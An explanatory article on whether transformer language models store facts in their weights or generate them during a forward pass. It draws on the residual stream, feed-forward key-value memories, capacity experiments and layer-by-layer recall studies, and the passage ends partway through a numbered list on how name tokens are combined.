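# Do transformers retrieve stored knowledge or generate it as they run? The evidence from the residual stream

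## The residual stream and the two accounts of where knowledge comes from

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to each piece that could come next. Nearly all such models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer asked which sport Michael Jordan played will usually name basketball, although the word doesn't appear in the question. Researchers call this factual recall, and they disagree about how it works inside the network. On the storage account, training encoded the fact in the model's fixed numbers, and the question makes the network retrieve it. On the flow account, those numbers hold only tendencies, and the model produces the knowledge as it runs. An engineer who wants to correct or delete a fact needs to know whether it is stored in a particular place, and so does anyone who wants to measure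 what a model knows or trace an answer back to the text the model learned from.

Much of the evidence comes from the residual stream, the vector (a list of numbers) that the network keeps for each piece of the text. Every layer adds its output to this vector.

### One prompt, layer by layer

An example is the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, given the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model is tiny by current standards, but it has the same basic design as its successors and its dimensions are easy to state.

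A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list of 50,257. This prompt yields six: "Michael", "Jordan", "plays", "the", "sport" and "of". Each token has its own row in an embedding table, a vector of 768 numbers, and the model adds another vector that marks the token's position. The sum is the starting state of the residual stream at that position. The rest of the network works only on these six vectors, and the one for "of" initially contains no information about Jordan.

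The vectors then pass through twelve layers, each with two parts. One part is a set of twelve attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to later ones. From the vector at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To compute its output at "of", the head multiplies the query there with the key at every position so far, converts the products into weights that sum to one, adds up the values using those weights and maps the result back to 768 numbers. If the query at "of" closely matches the key at "Jordan", most of what the head writes at "of" comes from "Jordan". Heads never draw on later positions, so the vector at "Jordan" depends only on "Michael" and "Jordan" and is the same whether the rest of the prompt is about his sport or his birthplace.

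The feed-forward layer, or MLP, transforms each position's vector independently of the others. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get 3,072 intermediate numbers, applies a function that reduces the negative ones to nearly zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to 768. These two matrices contain about two thirds of the numbers in each transformer layer, which is one reason people tend to look for stored facts there. An influential interpretation is that the first matrix holds patterns to match and the second holds what to add when a match occurs.

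Both parts add their results to the stream:

x(l+1) = x(l) + attention output + feed-forward output

Here x(l) is the vector at one position as it enters layer l. In GPT-2 the feed-forward layer reads the stream after attention has made its addition, and each part works on a rescaled copy of the vector, leaving the original as it was. Write a(l) for the attention output and m(l) for the feed-forward output, apply the rule twelve times, and the final vector is a plain sum:

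x(12) = x(0) + a(0) + m(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(11) + m(11)

The final vector in the residual stream is the starting vector plus twenty-four additions. A layer can't overwrite earlier content, but it can cancel it by adding its negative, as some components seem to do.

To get a prediction, the model takes the final vector at "of", rescales it, and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives 50,257 scores, which are then converted into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, the score for "basketball" splits into twenty-five parts (the rescaling aside), which show how much each layer contributed to it. Applying the same rescaling and multiplication to a vector from a middle layer shows which tokens already score highest there, a method known as the logit lens. Basketball is absent from the starting vector at "of" but dominates the final one,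 so whether the model retrieves the answer or generates it, it must do so in the additions, either at "of" itself or at an earlier position from which a head then copies the result.

A forward pass is one trip through all the layers, and it produces probabilities for a single token. Longer answers require running the model in a loop. In *Winter Garden*, Sloan writes this loop as code that picks a token from the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, until it reaches a special token or a length limit. One line of the code stands for the forward pass. The rest, including the loop, is ordinary programming outside the network's layers.

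### What lasts and what does not

The weights are the numbers in the matrices and the embedding table, about 124 million in this model. Training fixes them, and they are the same for every prompt. Activations are everything the model computes for a particular input, including the queries, keys and values, the intermediate numbers in the feed-forward layers, and the residual stream. At any depth, the stream for the Jordan prompt consists of six vectors, or 4,608 numbers. The software can discard the activations once the forward pass has produced its probabilities.

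The model does keep some results while it is producing an answer. Suppose it has chosen "basketball" and now runs on seven tokens. Heads never use later positions, so recomputing the first six would give exactly the same numbers as before. The software therefore saves their keys and values in the KV cache. For GPT-2 small, that is 18,432 numbers per token (a 768-number key and a 768-number value in each of twelve layers). The new forward pass computes only the seventh position and reads the keys and values for the first six from the cache.

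This cache contains activations from one text, so it is not a memory in the same sense as the weights. Nobody can rebuild deleted weights from a prompt, but if an engineer deletes the cache halfway through an answer, the software can rebuild it from the text so far and continue with the same probabilities, apart from rounding.

### Knowledge as flow

The plainest statement of the flow account is *Memory Isn't Real*, an undated essay without a byline. Its writer recalls giving a relative a detailed opinion on the death penalty, then realising that it rested on almost no earlier thought about the subject. The essay proposes that the opinion did not exist until the question was asked, whereas the usual explanation is that it had already formed unnoticed. It also proposes that language models show how this could happen, since they produce text "just in time" and store no information for later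 retrieval.

The essay's main example is the Pledge of Allegiance. When asked to recite it, a model first predicts "I". The loop appends "I" to the request, and the model predicts "pledge", then "allegiance", and so on to the end. It never consults a text of the Pledge. According to the essay, the weights contain no representation of the whole sequence, only parameters that make each next element likely given the ones before. If knowing the Pledge means having a complete copy of it somewhere, the model does not know it, although it can recite it without a mistake.

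The essay concedes that the Pledge is a special case, a single, tightly constrained sequence. A model that summarises a news article cannot have stored the summary beforehand. On this view, the weights instead hold "potentialities", or dispositions to respond. Each training sentence shifts the weights very slightly. The details of the sentence are soon lost, leaving a changed tendency to map inputs onto outputs.

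Elan Barenholtz, a psychologist at Florida Atlantic University, defends much the same position, though only the similarity of the argument connects him with the unsigned essay. His laboratory profile, *Elan Barenholtz*, describes a framework that treats memory, imagination and the sense of self as products of sequential generation, with no storage and retrieval. He has argued for the idea in his newsletter since at least mid-2025, in pieces such as *Sequences Are All You Need*. A hostile blog post, Ludditus' *So-called neuroscientist* (2025), includes a long transcript of a talk in which he narrows the dispute a good deal. He accepts that past events change the system and that the change affects what it does later, and he is content for people to call that memory, but he denies that the changed parameters represent "some specific set of facts".

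The Pledge example proves less than it seems to. A crude program with a long table of entries of the form "after these words, write this word" would also recite the Pledge one word at a time without containing a complete copy, yet each entry would literally be a stored item. So even if the weights don't contain the whole sequence, they may still contain smaller stored items. The word-by-word procedure also doesn't show what the network has computed by the time it writes "I". The essay cites research from Anthropic in which internal activity reflected words several steps ahead, and takes this as a sign of rich patterns, not of planning in the usual sense. Only experiments on the activations can determine how far ahead a model computes.

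Applying the argument to facts raises a more basic problem. The Jordan prompt needs only one token for its answer, and the model produces it in one forward pass, so the loop plays no part. The essay describes each prediction as a single mathematical operation. That is a fair description from outside, but inside GPT-2 small the operation consists of twelve layers and twenty-four additions at every position, and the essay doesn't explain what happens there. It closes by calling memory "less a well we dip into than a stream we stand within", where the stream is the sequence of outputs, or of mental states in a person. The residual stream instead runs up through the layers within one prediction.

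The essay's other argument concerns recombination. People can picture their mother's smile, and they can just as easily picture her doing a cartwheel into a ball pit, which they never saw. The writer takes this as the telltale sign that even the accurate picture was generated, not retrieved. But a system that stored a face and a cartwheel separately could also combine them. Recombination is therefore evidence against a store of finished scenes but not against a store of parts, which is roughly what proponents of retrieval have in mind.

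### Knowledge as storage

The storage account comes from interpretability, the field that studies what computations a trained network performs. When interpretability researchers write that a model stores the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball, they mean that an identifiable part of the weights responds to a vector representing Michael Jordan by adding a vector representing basketball, not that the model's file contains the sentence. These vectors are features, which are directions in activation space that represent properties such as "plays basketball". "Retrieval" refers to the process in the forward pass by which the name in the prompt activates the relevant weights, which write the feature into the residual stream. An attention head then carries the feature to the last position, where the final step converts it into a word.

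In this form, the account can be tested. If the fact is stored at a particular location, changing the weights there should change the stored fact. If the fact enters the stream at a particular place, replacing the activation there with the corresponding activation from a prompt about a tennis player should switch the answer to tennis. This procedure is called activation patching, and much of the experimental work depends on it.

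The account also has stronger and weaker versions. The strongest places each fact in a few neurons in one layer. A weaker version allows a fact to spread over many weights in several layers, as long as it can still be distinguished from other facts. The weakest version, which nobody disputes, is that the weights contain the information in some form. The prompt does not mention basketball, and the output depends only on the prompt and the weights (apart from the random draw when the loop picks a token), so the information that links Jordan to basketball must be in the weights. *Memory Isn't Real* accepts this when it describes the past as diffused through the network's weights, so the disagreement is about what form the information takes.

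Much confusion comes from switching between these versions. The lack of a text file inside a model doesn't show that it stores nothing, and the fact that its answers depend on the weights doesn't show that it looks them up.

### A distinction from 1986

Connectionists, who build models of the mind from simple units joined by weighted connections, drew the contrast long before transformers existed. James McClelland, David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton set it out in the opening chapter of Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel distributed processing* (1986). In most models of memory at the time, they wrote, knowledge was a static copy of a pattern, and retrieval meant finding the copy in long-term memory and transferring it to working memory. Their own models stored "the connection strengths between units that allow these patterns to be re-created", rather than the patterns themselves.

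That is partly the flow account. But the three went on using the words "stored" and "retrieve", and their examples support both accounts. One is a small network that describes the members of two gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Each member has his own unit, connected to units for his name, gang, age, education, marital status and occupation. When the modellers removed the information that a member called Lance was a burglar, the network filled it in, because the units for similar members became partly active and those members were burglars. The answer could have been wrong. When the modellers activated only the unit for the Jets, the network returned a typical Jet, who was single, in his twenties and had a junior high school education. Each of these properties was true of nine of the fifteen Jets, but no Jet had all three. The network had therefore produced a description that nobody had put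 into it. But every gang member also had a dedicated unit, which is about as separable and addressable as an item can be.

The chapter's other example does away with dedicated units, and it is worth working through because it pulls apart two ideas that the later debate tends to run together. Four units represent the sight of an object and four its smell, and sixteen connections join them. Let the sight of a rose be a pattern a of four numbers, each +1 or −1, and its smell a similar pattern b. Set the connection from sight unit j to smell unit i to

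w(i,j) = b(i) × a(j) / 4

When the network is presented with the sight of the rose, smell unit i receives the sum of w(i,j) × a(j) over the four sight units. Each a(j) multiplied by itself is 1, so the sum is b(i) × 4/4 = b(i). The network therefore reproduces the smell of the rose exactly, although its connections contain no copy of it. If one of the four sight numbers is missing, the network produces the same smell at three quarters of its strength.

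We can teach the network about steak as well by computing a matrix for steak with the same rule and adding it to the first, number by number. Each sight still brings back its own smell as long as the two sights are uncorrelated, meaning that their position-by-position products sum to zero. Every connection is now the sum of a rose part and a steak part, but subtracting the rose matrix still removes the rose association and leaves the steak association unchanged.

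So a memory can be spread over all the weights and still be separable, provided the patterns are different enough. Similar patterns interfere with each other under this simple rule. Better learning rules relax the restriction, but changing one association may then alter similar ones. Facts in a language model often overlap in this way. Thousands of people play basketball, and many people share Michael Jordan's first name. The essay may well be right that the past is diffused through the weights, but diffusion alone does not decide between the accounts. The choice depends on whether the facts can still be separated, and arithmetic on sixteen connections cannot establish that for a model with billions.

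### Three questions in one

The question of whether transformers retrieve knowledge or generate it mixes three separate questions, about persistence, separability and timing. The two accounts disagree only about separability and timing.

The residual stream does not persist between separate runs. For each new prompt, it starts again from that prompt's embeddings, and the model computes everything else from them using its weights. Running the Jordan prompt on two different days produces the same vectors, apart from rounding, because the same input goes through the same weights. Some commercial services keep the KV cache between requests that open with the same text, but this only avoids recomputing values that the text and weights already determine. All of this is consistent with the storage account, which holds that the knowledge is stored in the weights. The stream is a poor candidate for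 the memory itself, but it is a good place to look for evidence because knowledge shows up there during a run.

The question of separability is whether the weights hold items that can be singled out and addressed. An item is separable if changing or removing it leaves the rest intact. It is addressable if some pattern in the stream, such as the vector for Michael Jordan, reliably retrieves it. The rose had both properties. Researchers do not know how many facts in a large model have them, and some facts may have them while others do not.

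The question of timing is whether a fact enters the stream at one step or accumulates over many. In the sum above, one or two of the additions could supply almost all of the push towards "basketball", or a dozen could each supply a little. The stream gives fairly direct evidence on this question, because researchers can read it after every layer.

Timing doesn't settle separability, though people often treat it as if it does. Several separable stored items in different layers could each contribute part of the answer, so that it builds up slowly. One late layer could also write "basketball" in a single step, using weights so entangled that nobody could change this fact without damaging others. The predictions below are for the purer form of each account. *Memory Isn't Real* makes no claims about layers, so the right-hand column lists what should follow if the weights hold only tendencies.

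| What researchers can check | Storage account | Flow account |
|---|---|---|
| Separability: change the weights that matter most for one fact | The fact changes under every phrasing, and other facts stay as they were | The change spills over into related facts, or takes hold only for some phrasings |
| Separability: vary the wording around the same name | The same limited set of weights supplies the fact each time | The weights that matter shift with the context |
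| Timing: read the stream after each layer | The answer appears abruptly, after one or a few additions | The answer takes shape gradually, over many additions |
| Timing: patch in activations from a prompt about another athlete | Replacing the output of a few layers switches the answer | The answer switches only when many layers change together |

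## Feed-forward layers read as a lookup of stored associations

The storage account gets much of its plausibility from the way a feed-forward layer's arithmetic can be rearranged. Call the incoming vector x and the function between the layer's two matrices f. Let k_i be the weights in the first matrix that produce intermediate number i, and let v_i be the row of the second matrix that this number multiplies. Ignoring constant terms, the output is

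output = f(x·k_1) v_1 + f(x·k_2) v_2 + … = sum over i of f(x·k_i) v_i

Written like this, the layer resembles a table. Each k_i is a key, v_i is the value to return, and f(x·k_i) is a coefficient that sets how much of the value to return. GPT-2 small has 3,072 of these pairs in each layer, or 36,864 altogether. The layer compares the input with all its keys and adds up all the values, each multiplied by its coefficient, whereas an ordinary database returns only the entry whose key matches.

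Three pairs in two dimensions are enough to show the difference. Let f be ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

| Pair | Key | Value | Coefficient for input (1,0) | Coefficient for input (0.5,0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2,0) | (0,3) | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | (0,2) | (3,0) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | (1,1) | (1,1) | 1 | 1 |
| Output | | | (1,7) | (4,4) |

For the input (1,0), pair 1 supplies (0,6) and pair 3 adds (1,1). The result, (1,7), is mostly the first value, so it's fair to say that the layer looked something up. For (0.5,0.5), all three pairs have equal weight, and the result, (4,4), is a blend that equals none of the stored values. Three quarters of it comes from pairs 1 and 2, but it points in the same direction as the third value, so anyone who saw only the output might conclude that the layer had retrieved pair 3.

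The same weights can therefore act as a lookup table for one input and as a mixer for another. We can't tell from the algebra which behavior is more common in a trained model.

### What the pairs in a trained model contain

Earlier researchers had noticed that feed-forward layers resemble a table, but the influential study of the table's contents is *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). Geva and colleagues used a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 key-value pairs in each layer, and chose ten keys at random from every layer. They ran every prefix of every training sentence ("I", "I love", "I love dogs") through the model and, for each of the 160 keys, kept the 25 prefixes with the largest coefficients. Graduate students then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25.

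The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average, and between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted a pattern. In the lower nine layers, the patterns mostly concerned wording. For example, one key in the first layer responded to prefixes ending in "substitutes". In the higher layers, the patterns more often concerned meaning, and one key in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

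To test what the values contribute, Geva and colleagues multiplied each one by the model's output matrix, applying the logit lens to part of the weights. They compared the highest-scoring token with the word that followed the prefix that most strongly activated the key. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. In the upper layers agreement rose to 3.5%, against 0.0004% for random guessing. The upper values therefore contain some information about the next word, although more than 96% of the pairs still don't match. The test is strict because it checks only one prefix and one token, and comparing them this way is valid only if lower layers represent words in the same way as the output does.

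The most relevant result for the dispute is that a layer's output usually blends many pairs. In a test on 4,000 prefixes from outside the training set, a typical prefix activated 10% to 50% of a layer's pairs, or hundreds at once. In every layer, the top token of the summed output differed from the top token of every individual pair in at least 68% of cases. Real layers therefore behave more like the second input in the table than the first. When at least one pair's top token matched the layer's, it was a very common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time. Geva and colleagues suggest that single pairs may store very common patterns and that everything else requires combining pairs.

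The patterns the students identified were phrases and topics, and the students had no keys from an untrained network for comparison. This evidence falls short of finding "Michael Jordan" in a key and "basketball" in its value.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the features found by sparse autoencoders and transcoders are any easier to understand than the feed-forward pairs already in the model. Many researchers had by then stopped reading the pairs directly, because a single intermediate number often responds to several unrelated things. Instead, they trained sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few vectors from a long learned list. A transcoder is a variant that learns to predict the feed-forward layer's output from its input.

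One of their measures is an explanation score. A language model describes a feature from texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict whether the feature will respond to other texts. Separately, one of the researchers sorted 50 features from each source without knowing where they came from. "Superficial" features respond to a particular word or punctuation mark, and "conceptual" ones to a topic or sentiment. These are the results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model:

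| Source of the features | Explanation score | Conceptual | Superficial | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward pairs | 0.71 | 8 | 6 | 36 |
| Feed-forward pairs, ten most active only | 0.77 | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 9 | 6 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 0.79 | 11 | 16 | 23 |
| Feed-forward pairs, untrained network | 0.68 | not rated | not rated | not rated |

The model's own pairs do about as well as the specialised tools. But an untrained network, which can't have stored anything, scores 0.68, against 0.71 for the trained one. Similar texts produce similar vectors even when the weights are random, so almost any key will pick out texts that have something in common. A pattern that people can see in those texts is therefore weaker evidence that training stored a memory there. The finding that 36 of 50 features were uninterpretable also looks less favourable than the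 earlier finding of a pattern for every key. However, the earlier finding required a pattern to appear in only three of 25 prefixes, and the two studies used different models and texts.

Another test in the same benchmark checks whether facts are separable. It edits a model's features to change one attribute of an entity, such as the capital of Japan, and measures whether other attributes, such as its continent, stay the same. Editing feed-forward pairs in the same layer changed the target attribute only about 1% of the time and preserved the other attributes about 95% of the time. The sparse autoencoder did no better, changing the target 0.2% of the time and preserving the others 98.5% of the time. Because the edits rarely changed even their target, the high preservation rates don't show that the facts are separable.

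The tools also find different features. Of the transcoder's features, 66% had no close counterpart among the layer's own values, and only 3% had a near match. The transcoder may have separated real features that the layer's values blend together, or it may have invented features that the layer doesn't use. Ye and colleagues can't tell which. *Collection of some mech interp knowledge about transformers*, an informal summary by an interpretability researcher, similarly reports the field's folk wisdom that feed-forward layers store facts, but adds that the facts seem to be "distributed and non-trivial to localise".

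### How much the weights can hold

Researchers can measure how much a network has stored without knowing where it is stored. They train the network on facts that nobody could guess, so any correct answer must come from what it learned in training.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks on short biographies of invented people, each with a random name, gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They measured the networks' knowledge in bits, where each bit halves the possibilities for a name or an attribute. The biographies allow 12 months, 28 days and 200 years, or 67,200 birth dates, so a network that always gives the right date scores log2(67,200), about 16 bits, for each person. All the attributes together come to 47.6 bits. A network that divides its probability among several dates scores lower, and the measure gives no credit for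 writing good English around them.

GPT-2-style networks with 1 million to 500 million parameters (individual weights) stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a network would need about 258 million parameters to store the biographies of ten million people whose names come from a pool of 160 million. Each name adds 4 bits, bringing the total to 51.6 bits per person, or 516 million bits for everyone. The networks could also answer questions about the people after some further training, so they had learned more than how to recite the biographies.

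Rounding the weights to 8 bits each had a negligible effect on capacity, while rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Useless text in the training data reduced capacity more, cutting the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times by a factor of 20 when it made up seven eighths of the training tokens.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorisation differently, as the number of bits a trained network saves in encoding its training data. Their networks learned sequences of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. Anyone with the trained network can encode the sequence in fewer bits, because tokens to which the network assigns high probability need shorter codes. If it gives each correct token a probability of one half, for example, the code takes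 64 bits and the network has memorised the other 640.

As Morris and colleagues increased the amount of random data, total memorisation rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Increasing the precision of the weights from 16 bits to 32 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage.

The figures of 3.6 and 2 bits per parameter measure different things, so the first does not correct the second. Morris and colleagues count every token in the data, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and attributes, although their networks also had to learn the sentences around them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) nevertheless combines the two figures into a range of 2 to 4 bits to support estimating the undisclosed sizes of models from the facts they know. The constant varies more than that range suggests.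 *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter from an experiment with random labels that follows the method of Morris and colleagues.

These results challenge the flow account. *Memory Isn't Real* holds that the details of a training sentence are soon lost and only a changed tendency remains. But random birth dates follow no pattern that a general tendency could reproduce, so a network that gives thousands of them correctly must have kept the details. Results on ordinary text fit the essay better. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on web pages, memorisation of particular passages fell once the data exceeded the network's capacity. With the largest datasets, the networks completed passages they had never seen about as often as passages from their training data, so the apparent recitation that remained was generalisation.

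Capacity experiments also cast doubt on the idea that facts must be stored in feed-forward layers. Allen-Zhu and Li removed those layers entirely, and the networks still stored about 2 bits per remaining parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, removing the layers cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. Feed-forward layers may make facts easier to learn, but attention weights can also store them.

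### How overlapping associations remain readable

A capacity of 2 bits per parameter is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the table, in which each key-value pair holds one fact. A pair in GPT-2 small has 1,536 parameters, which could store about 3,000 bits at that rate. A single birth date would use about 0.5% of that. If real networks come anywhere near the measured capacity, their associations must share weights.

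The rose and the steak of 1986 already shared weights, and modern theory starts from the same rule. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, give every input x a random vector e(x) of length 1 and every output y a random vector u(y) of length 1, both with d numbers. To store a set of associations f, they multiply each output vector by its input vector and add up the resulting matrices:

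W = sum over x of u(f(x)) e(x)ᵀ

Given e(x), this matrix returns the right output vector plus a little of every other output vector, each scaled by the similarity between its input and x. The 1986 example had no such interference because the sights of the rose and the steak were uncorrelated. At most d vectors can be perfectly uncorrelated in d dimensions, which would seem to limit the matrix to d associations.

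A 768 by 768 matrix can hold far more than the 768 associations a naive count would allow, because a language model doesn't have to reproduce the output vector exactly. It only has to score the right token above the others. Two random vectors in d dimensions have a typical similarity of about 1/√d, or 0.036 when d is 768. The right token scores about 1. For a wrong token, each of the N stored associations contributes an error of roughly 1/d, but positive and negative errors partly cancel, so the total is only about √N/d. This stays small while N is well below d². The matrix can therefore hold a number of associations comparable to its 589,824 weights, apart from logarithmic factors.

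The result assumes that every input has its own output, and it can fail when many inputs share one. Suppose 5,000 players share the answer "basketball", and the prompt names a tennis player. Each basketball player adds an error of about 0.036 to the score for "basketball". Together these errors come to roughly √(5000/768), or 2.5, well above the score of 1 that the right answer would get.

A feed-forward layer can reduce this interference because it has the function f between its two matrices. In the construction by Nichani and colleagues, the layer approximates

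output = sum over x′ of u(f(x′)) (e(x)·e(x′))^k

Raising each similarity to the power k suppresses weak matches. With k = 3, a similarity of 0.1 shrinks to 0.001, while a perfect match stays at 1. Again, the number of associations such a layer can hold grows in proportion to its number of parameters.

In this construction, the keys are random and every value contains a small share of every association, so no key-value pair belongs to any one fact. Each input still retrieves its own output, and anyone who knew the terms of the sum could subtract one association from all the values and leave the others in place. By the definitions given earlier, the facts are both addressable and separable, even though inspecting single pairs would show only blends. Failing to find facts in single pairs is therefore weak evidence against storage. However, nobody has such a list of terms for a trained language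 model, and training may produce weights of a quite different form, including vectors whose arrangement encodes how things are related.

Nichani and colleagues also studied a complete one-layer transformer that has to find a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", among irrelevant tokens. They proved that it can answer every question if the number of either attention weights or feed-forward weights grows in proportion to the number of facts (again up to logarithmic factors). In their experiments, trained networks could trade one kind of weight for the other, which fits the networks that stored biographies without any feed-forward layers. A simplified version of the model first learned to respond only to the relation, so a question about the capital of France would produce a capital, but not necessarily Paris. It learned to use the country later.

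Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, later stored the same set of facts with 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the earlier design, but they found that storing more facts per parameter makes a layer harder for the rest of the transformer to use. The margin, which is the gap in score between the right answer and its closest rival, helps explain why. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, point out that attention delivers a slightly distorted key because it mixes in information from other words in the prompt. A layer that answers correctly by only a small margin when given the exact key will fail on the distorted one. In their experiment, the transformer's accuracy lagged until the margin was well above zero.

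Garcia and colleagues also prove a theorem that sounds as if it settles the matter in favour of storage. Take F inputs x_1 to x_F, and let y_i be the layer's output for x_i. Then for any input z,

output(z) = (1/F) × sum over i of y_i K(x_i, z)

where K measures how similar two inputs look after the first half of the layer, corrected for overlap among the examples. Every feed-forward layer is thus exactly equivalent to a memory that returns a weighted mixture of stored outputs. But the "stored" examples can be any inputs that are varied enough for the correction to work, and the y_i are simply whatever the layer produces for them. The theorem holds just as well for an untrained layer with random weights. It is useful for calculating how much associations interfere, but it can't show that training wrote any particular fact into the layer. The constructions themselves have so far only worked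 in one-layer transformers with artificial facts, and Nichani and colleagues leave open whether large models do anything similar.

### One matrix product, two readings

A single matrix multiplication raises the same difficulty. Beckmann (2026) observes in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* that it can always be described in two ways. Suppose two input features have strengths (2,1), and the weight matrix has rows (1,0,3) and (0,4,1).

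The same matrix multiplication can be read by rows or by columns. In the row reading, each input feature adds its own row, scaled by the feature's strength, which gives 2 × (1,0,3) + 1 × (0,4,1) = (2,4,7). This looks like recall, since the content is stored in the weights and the input only triggers it. In the column reading, each output feature is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The third column is (3,1), so the third output is again 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. This looks like combination, in which the weights define a pattern to detect.

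Some cases are still easier to describe as retrieval, and others as combination. In Beckmann's idealised example, the first matrix of a feed-forward layer combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into a feature for the person, and the second recalls "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player" from it. A network that detects a circle from pieces of its edge seems to be combining them, and it would be odd to say that it retrieves information about circles. Beckmann considers whether the difference is only in which description people find helpful. If so, part of the dispute between storage and flow would be about words.

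He also proposes a measurement that might turn it into a question of fact. For each output feature, take the column of weights that feed into it and calculate the connectivity ratio:

connectivity ratio = max|w| / sum|w|

The column (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) has a ratio of 0.9/1.0 = 0.9. One input contributes nearly all of the total, which suggests recall. The column (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) has a ratio of 0.3/0.9 = 0.33, the lowest possible with three inputs, which suggests combination.

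The ratio is untested, but Beckmann describes two ways to test it on a trained model. Researchers could check whether columns with high ratios correspond to recognisable associations, such as a person and a sport. If they didn't, the ratio would be measuring something other than recall. Researchers could also plot the ratios of many output features. Two peaks would suggest that recall and combination are distinct kinds of operation, while a single broad hump would suggest that they differ only in degree.

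Either test needs weights between features, because individual neurons usually mix several features. Researchers would first have to extract the features with a tool such as a transcoder, and because of the mismatch Ye and colleagues found, the ratio might reflect the tool more than the model.

Shared answers also distort this ratio. Imagine that 1,000 players' names each connect to "plays basketball" with a weight of 0.9. Any one name can bring up the fact by itself, yet the ratio is 0.9/900, or 0.001, so the column counts as an extreme case of combination. Beckmann mentions a variant that could avoid this by first multiplying each weight by the strength of its input on a particular forward pass. For the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", only one name would be active, and the ratio would be close to 1. But the variant classifies what happens on one prompt, so the result could change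 with the wording. If a prompt described Jordan only as a Chicago guard who wore number 23, several weak clues might activate "plays basketball" together, and the same column of weights would count as combination.

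## How a fact is built up across layers at the name in the prompt

When a model completes the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", much of the recall takes place at "Jordan", the last token of the name and the first position where the model has both parts of it. Attention heads use only the current and earlier positions, so whatever the layers add at "Jordan" can't depend on the words "plays the sport of". Since 2023, several groups have followed the residual stream vector at this position from layer to layer to find out what the model adds to it and when.

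### From the name to the answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out the overall sequence in the 48-layer version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and in GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. They gave each model about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the correct completion is "Apple".

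Geva and colleagues mainly used attention knockout, which prevents the attention heads at one position from reading another. Only heads move information between positions, so this shows whether anything important travels between the two. (Causal tracing, a related method, looks for where information is held.) They stopped the final position from reading the name across a window of neighbouring layers. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Stopping it from reading the other words of the prompt cut the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The final position therefore takes in the relation ("is owned by") before it takes in information from the name, regardless of their order in the sentence.

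To see what the name's vector contains by then, they applied the logit lens at the last token of the name and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. In the upper-middle layers, nearly half of these appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's tokens included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". When they used the average of a name's starting embeddings instead, only 4.1% of tokens matched in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so the layers must have added most of the related words, a process they call enrichment. Most of this enrichment came from early feed-forward layers. When the researchers set the feed-forward output to zero for ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2, the share of matching tokens in later layers fell by about 88%. Removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

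The last step is extraction, in which heads at the final position read the enriched vector and write the answer. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the output of at least one attention layer at the final position had the correct answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. In the name's own vector, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so the heads do more than pass on a finished answer. Some of the association is also in the heads' own weights. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one head mapped a token of the name to the answer.

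Enrichment looks much like what the storage account describes: early layers detect a name and add related information that isn't in the prompt. But the test counts related words, not facts. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, GPT-2's vector favoured "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Such a vector contains useful information about the region, but not a correct record. The logit lens is also least reliable in early layers, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge, and may miss facts that the vector represents in another form.

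### How the tokens of a name come to stand for one person

Before a model can add facts about Michael Jordan, it has to combine his first and last names, since neither identifies him on its own. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied this step in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind, using Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They chose 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football and for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

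The researchers then removed or simplified parts of the network for as long as it could still name the sports. What remained was a fairly short procedure:

1. Heads in layers 0 and 1 (the count starts from zero) copy the earlier parts of the name to its last token. For names of two tokens, the researchers could replace this with a plain sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname.
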